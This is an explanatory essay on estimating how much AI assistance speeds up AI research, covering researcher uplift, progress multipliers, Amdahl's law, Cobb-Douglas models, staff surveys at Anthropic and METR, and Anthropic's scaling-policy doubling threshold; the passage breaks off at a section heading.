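# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: the methods and their biases

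## What is being measured

The AI R&D progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the research that makes AI better. If a laboratory with AI tools makes the same improvements in one month that would have taken two months without them, its multiplier is 2. AI companies now use their own models heavily to build the next ones, so the multiplier affects how soon more capable systems arrive.

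Nobody can directly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, because there is no otherwise identical laboratory without AI tools. Every estimate therefore compares what was observed with an imagined version of the same work done without AI. People also use "speedup" and "productivity" for several different quantities, and one of these can increase fourfold while another increases by only a third.

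### How AI research is done

A company can improve its models by using more computing power ("compute") to train them, or by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research needed to find better algorithms into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together data. They run the experiments, using many machines at once for large ones, and watch for failures. Then they analyze the results, which lead to new ideas.

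Experiments also need compute, which is always in short supply. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, sketches a typical month at a leading company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with tiny runs in between to debug code. Ideas that work in tiny runs are tried in small ones, and the best of those that still work eventually go into the big run. The chips are rarely idle, because while one team writes code, another is running an experiment. A researcher who writes code faster therefore doesn't get more chips.

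Kokotajlo and Lifland also split the work into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expected AI to take over implementation first, since code is plentiful as training data and easier to check than a judgment about which experiment is worth running. So far that looks right. Anthropic describes engineers who now direct and review code written by its Claude models instead of typing it themselves, though it warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain. AI tools also help with analysis by drawing plots and spotting patterns across runs. There is less evidence about choosing ideas, but Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks.

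### The imagined baseline

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier as the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help that would equal one week with it. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI help produces as much progress as five weeks without it. Compute may not grow by more than a trivial amount in either case, so the multiplier excludes gains from larger training runs.

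The "without" side, the no-AI counterfactual, can't exclude AI altogether, because AI is what the researchers are studying. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the hypothetical lab run experiments on its models and use them in a "static role" in training, for instance to generate synthetic data. Its staff may not use AI to think up, rank or code experiments.

The definition also needs a cutoff for how old an AI must be before the imaginary staff may use it as an assistant. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out models from after 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, discusses a claim Anthropic made about its Mythos Preview model. It measures a related quantity against a much older baseline of either no AI assistance or only the AIs of 2020.

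The multiplier depends on the baseline year. Suppose that a laboratory progresses 1.20 times as fast as it would with no AI newer than 2022, and that the models of 2023 gave a 5 percent speedup over those of 2022. Against a baseline of no AI newer than 2023, the same laboratory has a multiplier of 1.20 / 1.05, or about 1.14. The later baseline reduces the measured gain by more than a quarter, although the laboratory is working at the same speed. The same correction lowers a multiplier of 3 to 2.86, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. The baseline year therefore matters mostly for early estimates, which were close to 1, and for comparisons between those and later ones. An older baseline is cleaner in principle, but it requires people to remember how they worked years ago.

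### From a faster task to faster AI

Four quantities need to stay apart. The last column gives their values for an invented laboratory.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without | 4, for coding |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it | 2 |
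| Progress multiplier | The rate of algorithmic progress with current AI assistance, divided by the rate without it, all other inputs held equal | 1.5 |
| Overall speedup | The factor by which AI capabilities as a whole improve faster, counting gains from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms | 1.3 |

Ana works at this laboratory. Before AI tools, she spent 20 of her 40 weekly hours on code and the other 20 on meetings, reading results and deciding what to try next. Now she does the same coding in 5 hours. Her task speedup is 4 on coding and 1 on everything else, so she finishes her old week's work in 25 hours, 1.6 times as fast as before.

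She spends the 15 hours she saves on more coding, including extra experiments and a dashboard she would never have built by hand. Her new week contains 20 hours of AI-assisted coding, which would take 80 hours without AI, plus the same 20 hours of everything else. Without AI, this work would take 100 hours instead of 40, or 2.5 times as long.

Ana's speedup is 1.6 times on her old tasks and 2.5 times on her new ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in a note on task substitution that the gain in the value of a person's work, or value uplift, should lie between the two. The 1.6 is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting her time toward tasks that AI has made faster. The 2.5 is too high because it includes all the time she would have needed to code a dashboard by hand, which wasn't worth doing. In a survey from the same month, METR (2026) therefore asked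 separately about speed and value, with value meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

Suppose AI lets Ana and all her colleagues get as much research done as they would if they worked twice as fast without it. The researcher uplift is then 2. But the supply of chips has not doubled, so their extra experiments have to wait in a queue, and the laboratory finds better algorithms only 1.5 times as fast. Larger training runs still arrive at the old pace because they depend on money and chip deliveries, so capabilities as a whole improve only about 1.3 times as fast. These figures are made up, but they shrink from one step to the next roughly as Greenblatt's guesses about real laboratories do.

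Estimates of how much AI speeds up research can appear to conflict because they measure different quantities. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that researcher uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2, although Anthropic had written in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa suggested that the two estimates probably concerned different things and could both be right.

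### What "4x more productive" can mean

A similar confusion prompted Greenblatt's essay. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview without publicly explaining what the figure meant. Greenblatt lists four things people could mean by such a figure.

One is *serial labor acceleration*, also called researcher uplift. A factor of 4 means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates a factor of 10 by imagining each researcher in a time warp bubble, living through ten days for every day outside. Greenblatt thought a true factor of 4 very unlikely at the time, and wrote that believing it would radically shorten his forecast of how long AI will take to automate AI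 research.

*Parallel labor acceleration* expresses the gain in headcount instead of speed. A factor of 4 means that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff with people of similar skill and knowledge, all working without AI. This gain is a good deal smaller than making the original staff four times faster, because more people have to coordinate, and they can't start a step that depends on another until that one is finished. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a tenfold serial gain by hiring any number of people.

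*Current work acceleration* is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. In Ana's case it is 2.5, which includes the work on her dashboard. Kwa gives real examples like the dashboard from METR, including a tool to visualize the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. A person could truthfully report a factor of 4 for a week full of such work even if AI sped up their research by much less.

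The last measure is the *fraction of work done by AIs*. Greenblatt warns against converting this fraction into a speedup, such as a factor of 4 when AI does three quarters of the work. Depending on how one counts, AIs doing 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration. People still spend time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't clear whose share that time belongs to. In Ana's new week, AI wrote code that would have taken 80 of the 100 unassisted hours. Converting that fraction would make her 5 times as productive, although her laboratory's researcher uplift is 2.

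### The doubling threshold

These distinctions have practical weight because of a rule that Anthropic has set for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the acceleration it sets two conditions:

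- (a) Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with the pace it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three model generations, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
- (b) It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to causes such as more staff or more compute, so that further acceleration looks likely if the trend goes on.

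Condition (a) is about overall speedup. Researchers use *effective compute* to put bigger training runs and better algorithms on one scale. METR (2025) defines the gain between an older and a newer model as the factor by which compute would have had to increase for the older algorithms to match the newer model. Anthropic also uses this measure in its illustration, where training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

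To meet the threshold in this example, if training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). An overall speedup of 2 therefore requires a progress multiplier of 3 and an even higher researcher uplift. Anthropic cautions that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

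Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear. Crossing the threshold calls for stricter measures, such as keeping and analyzing logs of all critical AI development work and publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. In a filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expects from future models. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it already.

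### Kinds of evidence

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects, including staff surveys and the share of spending that goes to capital. They advise using the metrics together because none is reliable alone. The evidence on the speedup itself also comes in several kinds, which relate to different quantities.

Surveys are the most flexible method, because researchers can give an opinion on any of the four quantities if the question makes clear which one it is about. In controlled trials, experimenters let people use AI on some tasks but not others, which gives a task speedup for those tasks. Companies also hold records of how much code their staff merge and who or what wrote it. These records are most useful for measuring current work and the fraction of work done by AIs, and estimating researcher uplift from them requires a model of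 how research works. Another method is to time an AI system on a research problem that people have already solved.

Other analysts infer the speedup from the results of research. They look for a date when models' capabilities began to improve faster, or when the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance began to fall faster. A change in the capability trend is evidence about overall speedup, while a change in the compute trend is evidence about the progress multiplier. Either change could have causes other than AI assistance, such as a hiring spree or a new training method.

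Much of the best evidence is held inside AI companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers saw extensive non-public data, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

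## How faster tasks become faster progress

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 10 times faster and does nothing for the other half. In a job that used to take 10 hours, the half that AI speeds up now takes half an hour, and the rest still takes 5 hours. The whole job takes 5.5 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even an AI that did its half instantly would only double the speed, because the other 5 hours would remain.

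This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If AI speeds up a share p of the old work by a factor of s, then

whole-job speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Once s is large, raising it further adds little to the overall speedup. Raising the speedup on half of the work from tenfold to a hundredfold increases the overall speedup from 1.82 to 1.98. Extending the tenfold speedup from half of the work to 90 percent increases it to 5.3.

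The same thing happens to whole companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company's engineers produced more code, and that employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. So even if most people at a company work four times as fast, the company's progress can speed up much less if they all wait for the same few reviewers. Bottlenecks can also ease. For example, Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs before Anthropic's engineers merge them.

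### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks. Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, used to spend half her week coding and now codes 4 times as fast, so the law gives her a speedup of 1.6. But she also writes much more code than before, and the extra code is worth something. How much depends on whether more code can make up for a shortage of her other work.

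Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Kwa compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, where more of one is little use without more of the other. Inputs with a high elasticity are like butter and margarine. For a researcher who divides the week as well as possible, Kwa gives the formula

researcher uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

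where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI and g is the task speedup on coding. For Ana, β is 0.5 and g is 4. With σ at 0, she can't replace anything with code, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and its answer of 1.6. With σ at 2 the answer is 2.5. At exactly 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the answer approaches g^β, which for Ana is the square root of 4, or 2.

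Ana's fourfold task speedup therefore becomes a researcher uplift of about 2, or possibly as low as 1.6 if code is a poor substitute for thinking and talking.

### Adding experiment compute

Researchers who work faster still have to share the same supply of chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a scenario in which AI supplies abundant research labor. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labor wouldn't bring enormous speedups.

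Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a formula:

algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, labor means researcher uplift and compute means experiment compute. Both are measured relative to the same laboratory without AI, so both start at 1. If only labor changes, the left side is the progress multiplier.

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents add up to 1, so a laboratory with 10 times the labor and 10 times the compute would progress 10 times as fast. Doubling labor alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37. Every further doubling of labor multiplies the rate by 1.46 again, so the rate has no ceiling, although each extra unit of labor adds less than the one before.

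Greenblatt offers the formula as a guess for increases of less than about 30 times. It covers only the rate of progress at a given moment and doesn't account for discoveries tending to get harder as the easy ones run out.

### If labor can't replace compute

Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. In the more general form, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, σ can take other values. The paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to research compute and labor. With Greenblatt's exponents as the weights, it becomes

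algorithmic progress = (0.55 × labor^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the fixed supply of chips limits how much labor can speed up progress. At σ = 0.5, an uplift of 4 gives a progress multiplier of 1.7, an uplift of 12 gives 2.0, and no uplift gives more than 2.2. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and labor can speed up progress more. At σ = 2, uplifts of 4 and 12 give multipliers of 2.4 and 5.5. Cobb-Douglas gives 2.1 and 3.9 for the same uplifts.

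For small uplifts, then, the choice of σ makes a modest difference, and for large ones it decides the answer.

AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff for years, which is a reason to doubt that σ is very low. If neither input could substitute for the other, and extra researchers would have been of some use when compute was much scarcer, labor would be the scarce input by now, and speeding it up would bring enormous gains. That is hard to reconcile with researchers who say they are waiting for chips. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a hard bottleneck, but isn't sure of the exact form.

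### Adding larger training runs

Greenblatt guesses that better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and growth in training compute for about one third. AI assistance speeds up the first part and leaves the second alone, so

overall speedup = 2/3 × progress multiplier + 1/3

Progress here means growth on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up. When a laboratory triples both, each tripling adds the same amount of progress.

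Greenblatt's example starts with a researcher uplift of 4. Raising 4 to the power of 0.55 gives a progress multiplier of about 2.15. Two thirds of 2.15, plus one third, gives an overall speedup of about 1.75. Conversely, an overall speedup of 2 requires a progress multiplier of 2.5, which requires a researcher uplift of 5.3.

In Ana's laboratory, the uplift of 2 becomes a progress multiplier of 1.46 and an overall speedup of 1.31, so a fourfold speedup in coding makes AI improve about 30 percent faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly converts 1.6 times the labor productivity into about 1.2 times the overall rate of progress. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result.

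Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible." The table shows the results for each exponent. Each cell gives the progress multiplier and then the overall speedup, with experiment compute held fixed and algorithms supplying two thirds of progress.

| Researcher uplift | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 / 1.09 | 1.25 / 1.17 | 1.33 / 1.22 |
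| 2.8 | 1.36 / 1.24 | 1.76 / 1.51 | 2.06 / 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.52 / 1.34 | 2.14 / 1.76 | 2.64 / 2.09 |
| 12 | 2.11 / 1.74 | 3.92 / 2.95 | 5.69 / 4.13 |

Three of the rows use estimates of uplift at Anthropic. Kwa derived about 2.8 from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge, 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey about Mythos Preview, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 from Anthropic staff using the company's internal models. At an uplift of 1.5, the exponent hardly matters, since AI progress speeds up by between 9 and 22 percent. At 4, whether Anthropic has crossed its doubling threshold depends on the exponent. At 12, the highest resulting rate of AI progress is more than twice the lowest.

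Nobody has measured this exponent well. To measure it directly, a lab would have to change the speed of its researchers while keeping its chips fixed, or the reverse, but in practice both grow together. Economists often estimate such exponents from spending, because in a competitive market a company with a Cobb-Douglas function spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. AI companies spend more on compute than on researchers, which would suggest a labor exponent below 0.5, but much of that compute goes to training runs and to serving customers, and the markets for top researchers and advanced chips are far from competitive.

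### How much uplift doubles progress

In April 2026 Anthropic published a far higher estimate than Greenblatt's of the uplift needed to speed up overall progress. Its system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's capabilities and risks) put the productivity uplift at about 4, based on the staff survey. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through this channel "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or around 40.

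Greenblatt was very skeptical. By the formula above, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than 5 times as fast. Greenblatt estimated that an uplift of around 5 would double overall progress, and understood that it would take about 8 in the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Kwa's figure is lower, at 3.5, but that is the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress alone, which isn't enough to meet Anthropic's threshold.

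Fairly ordinary changes to two constants can produce the large gap between 5 and 40. The next table gives the researcher uplift needed for an overall doubling. In the last column, algorithms and training compute contribute equally, as they do in the example in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy where both triple in a year.

| Labor exponent | Algorithms supply two thirds of progress | Algorithms supply half of progress |
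|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

An even split and a labor exponent of 0.3 give 39, almost exactly Anthropic's figure of 40. The match could be a coincidence, since Anthropic hasn't published its model. Greenblatt asked the company to either write the model up or let outsiders review it. Greenblatt also suggested a more innocent explanation: if survey respondents mostly reported a general impression of how useful the AI was, Anthropic may only have meant that progress would double by the time the survey result reached 40.

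Lowering the elasticity below 1 would raise the required uplift much faster than changing either constant would. With σ = 0.5 and a two-thirds share for algorithms, overall progress could be at most 1.8 times as fast without extra compute, so no uplift would be large enough to double it.

Anthropic's later statements are hard to reconcile with a requirement of 40. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August described a substantial research speedup from AI that fell short of doubling. It says that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it might plausibly have passed 2 already. If the April conversion were right, Anthropic's researchers would by then have had an uplift of nearly 40, more than three times what they informally reported in the autumn. The simplest explanation is that the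 April conversion was too pessimistic.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of 10. Much of what analysts count as better algorithms may be better training data. Another large part may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, the two terms in Greenblatt's sum aren't really separate, because a laboratory can't get the full benefit of those changes until it has the chips for a larger run.

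### Running the calculation backwards

The same steps also work in reverse, starting from a measured change in the pace of AI progress. Cotra used them this way in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

For better algorithms to double the overall pace while training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain. The next step uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so the labor exponent is 0.5. Algorithmic progress therefore scales with the square root of labor, and squaring the speedup gives a researcher uplift of between 4 and 9.

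The low end of this range allows for much of the acceleration to have other causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to imply that AI assistance accounts for an overall speedup of 1.7. With two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, that requires a progress multiplier of 2.05, which Cotra's method squares to get an uplift of 4.2. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold overall speedup is much larger than the effect of making employees 1.7 times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

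Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because ideas get harder to find. Before AI contributed much, each improvement took more work than the last, but companies kept progress at a steady rate by hiring more people and buying more chips. A laboratory that moves faster reaches the harder problems sooner, before the extra people and chips have arrived.

If a laboratory's algorithms start to improve 2.5 times as fast as before and the exponent is 0.5, the initial uplift must be 6.25. After six months, the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the old rate, so it is working on problems it would otherwise have reached nine months later. As an illustration, assume these problems take 30 percent more research effort than the growth in staff and chips has covered. The laboratory then needs 3.25 times the effort (2.5 × 1.3) to keep up the pace, which requires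 an uplift of 10.6.

In this example, the progress multiplier has also risen to 3.25, although algorithms are still improving only 2.5 times as fast as before. Without AI, the laboratory would now be progressing more slowly than it used to, because it would face the harder problems with ordinary staff. A comparison with the historical trend therefore understates the multiplier once a laboratory has been ahead of schedule for some time.

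Cotra notes that an uplift of about 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but calls the estimate very uncertain. The agreement is weak support for the estimate. The range of 4 to 9 allows for different rates of algorithmic progress but keeps the labor exponent at 0.5. With Greenblatt's range of exponents, the same doubling or tripling of algorithmic progress could require an uplift anywhere from 2.7 to 39, even before ideas get harder to find, so almost any survey result above 3 would fit.

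The calculation also depends on experiment compute having stayed on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. Researchers who work faster can use more chips, so a company with a large AI uplift has a strong incentive to give them more. If experiment compute doubled relative to its old path, then by Greenblatt's formula a researcher uplift of 3.0 would double the overall pace of progress, instead of 5.3. If compute and labor rose by the same factor, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough.

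## Asking researchers

In a counterfactual survey, people compare their current work with what they would be doing without AI. They observe only the first, so every answer is partly a guess. But surveys are cheap, and a company can use them to assess models that nobody outside it can test.

Researchers' answers depend on exactly what they are asked to imagine. Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, can truthfully answer 2.5 if someone asks how many times as long last week's tasks would have taken her without AI, and 2 if someone asks the same about work of equal value. She might say 3 if asked how many copies of herself, without AI, it would take to replace her, because the copies would have to keep each other informed. If the question is how much faster her laboratory finds better algorithms with AI, the right answer is about 1.5, though she can't tell that from her own work.

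### Separating value from speed

Between February and April 2026, METR asked the same 349 technical workers several of these questions. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". It also asked them to imagine their team replacing them with equally skilled people who had no AI, and to estimate "how many copies of you would it need to hire". A third question was what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. METR also asked about speed, or how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

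The median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2, and the median answer on speed was 3. Using the speed answer of 3 in Greenblatt's formulas, instead of an uplift of 2, would raise the estimated gain in overall AI progress from 31 to 55 percent.

The value answers didn't fit together as METR had expected. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half its value in one month without AI, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, since a team loses time coordinating, but found no clear sign of this. Perhaps many respondents had a general sense of how much AI helps them and gave a number to match, whatever the wording. The wording must have mattered somewhat, though, because the speed answers were so much higher.

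On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure agrees with what developers in a METR trial believed at the time, but the trial found that they overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so the agreement doesn't show that the figure is accurate.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI agents more capable than METR found plausible. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected this raised the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

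To see whether people's behavior would match their estimates, METR asked them how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent of salary. Such a large share fits the idea that the tools are very useful, but METR considers it weak evidence because some people offered more than their entire estimated wage, and because employers get most of the gain when an employee produces more.

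### Asking for the multiplier itself

METR didn't ask about the progress of AI as a whole, but the AI Futures Project did, in a small survey of frontier AI researchers between November 2024 and March 2025. It asked, "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?", compared with having no AI newer than 2022. The project summarized four researchers' answers as about 1.1 to 1.2 for a whole company. It later listed five answers: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest came from someone who had left frontier research.

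The project's forecasters thought even these numbers were too high. They expected researchers to underestimate how much the limited supply of chips constrains progress. They also judged from answers to other questions that at least two respondents hadn't understood the difference between faster labor and faster progress.

The AI 2027 website gave a multiplier of only 1.05 for December 2024. One critic worried that cutting a 20 percent speedup to 5 percent after the fact could throw away a real signal. The forecasters replied that the website's early figures were rough guesses, made mostly independently of the survey, and that the website allowed 2023 models in its baseline while the survey didn't.

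These two corrections could explain the whole difference. If the respondents who said 1.2 were describing researcher uplift, Greenblatt's formula converts their answer to a progress multiplier of 1.11. If the models of 2023 already gave a 5 percent speedup, as in the earlier illustration, moving the baseline forward a year lowers that to 1.05. The 5 percent is invented, so the exact match means little.

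### Anthropic's first staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly, changing the questions between surveys. Its *Claude at Work Survey* included the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Most of the options were bands such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time", and the highest option was "more than 100%" more. Someone who felt 10 times as productive therefore had to tick the same box as someone who felt slightly more than twice as productive.

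In August 2025, Anthropic studied how AI affected the productivity of 132 of its engineers and researchers, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They used Claude in 60 percent of their work and reported getting 50 percent more done, two to three times the gain of a year earlier. They also said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise.

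We can use that last figure to estimate how much the extra tasks matter. Since 27 percent of 60 percent is 16 percent, about a sixth of the respondents' work would not have been done without Claude. If that work was as valuable as the rest, getting 50 percent more done is a value uplift of 1.5. If it was worthless, the uplift is 1.5 × 0.84, or 1.26. The true value is presumably between the two. This estimate treats the percentages as shares of output, although some respondents may have been thinking of hours.

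### The February 2026 survey

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a survey of 16 staff for a different purpose: to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could fill in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model could.

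METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as different as 1 in 1,000 and 49 percent. Even if all 16 had picked it, their answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

The framing also favored a particular answer. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to that decision. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

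Even so, five of the 16 at first chose one of the less reassuring answers. Anthropic messaged those five directly, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with people whose first answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the less reassuring answers biases the result even without any pressure, because mistakes in the other direction stay uncorrected.

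One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't answer. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

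METR considered the sample of 16 small but rated this a minor issue. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, especially when they have to guess what a model they have barely used could do with better tools. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

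The question about replacing a researcher is also poorly suited to estimating the speedup. METR pointed out that AI could take over all the coding, running and analyzing of experiments while people kept choosing the direction. Progress might then be much faster, even though every respondent could correctly say that the model hadn't replaced a researcher.

### From 4 to 12

The much-discussed figure of 4 comes from a poll of about 130 people on Anthropic's workplace Slack. Anthropic reported the poll in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and later said the figure was probably too high because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. The informal reports of about 12 that Cotra cites come from Slack polls in October.

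| Survey | Respondents | What the question was about | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from November 2024 | 4 frontier researchers | Algorithmic progress of a whole company | 1.1–1.2 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Amount done in the same time | 1.5 |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of one's own work | 1.4–2 |
| METR, February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Speed on one's own tasks | 3 |
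| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 130 staff | Productivity with Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff on Slack | Uplift from internal models | 12 |

The answers rise about tenfold in two years, but only part of the rise can be due to better AI. The frontier researchers in the top row were estimating a quantity much smaller than one person's productivity. Anthropic's August 2025 form had no option for a number like 12. METR's respondents, who answered the same question about several dates, reported a much slower rise, from 1.3 to 2 in a year, but most of them had no access to the internal models behind the highest figure.

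The tripling between April and October is harder to dismiss, since both figures come from Slack polls at one company. If staff overestimated the uplift by the same factor in both polls, it still tripled. Misjudgment could explain the whole increase only if staff had become much worse at judging their own productivity between the polls.

### Imagining abundant labor

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies. Each copy had the employee's skills but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much cognitive labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

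Each interview began with a real project that the researcher had worked on for at least a month. The researcher estimated how long it would have taken in the imagined company and explained what would have kept the project from going faster. The interviewer then asked about AI progress as a whole, and how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

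Forethought summarizes the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. The most cautious researcher thought that a major project would go only 50 percent faster despite all the extra labor, and that ten years of progress would take four or five years. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. The others disagreed about whether the speedup would fade. One expected the next three years' worth of progress to come 10 times as fast but the next ten years' worth only about 3 times as fast, while another expected a greater speedup over the longer period.

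The staff polls asked people to estimate how much labor AI adds, whereas Forethought specified the amount of labor and asked people to estimate the resulting progress. The interviews are therefore evidence about how uplift converts to progress, not about how much AI was helping in 2024, and their numbers aren't comparable to the 4 or the 12. Suppose again that algorithms supply two thirds of progress. If 900 times the labor is an uplift of 900, speedups of 2 to 20 imply a labor exponent between 0.13 and 0.50. But 30 copies of a person accomplish less than one person working 30 times as fast. If the additional copies added nothing, the uplift would be only 30, and the same answers would imply an exponent between 0.27 and 1. Greenblatt's 0.55 falls within this second range, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would.

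The researchers disagreed just as widely about particular bottlenecks. One thought that dividing people and chips better between projects could speed up a whole project by a factor of 10 to 100, while another estimated a gain of 5 percent. Forethought found all five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fairly fast progress.

### Which way the answers are biased

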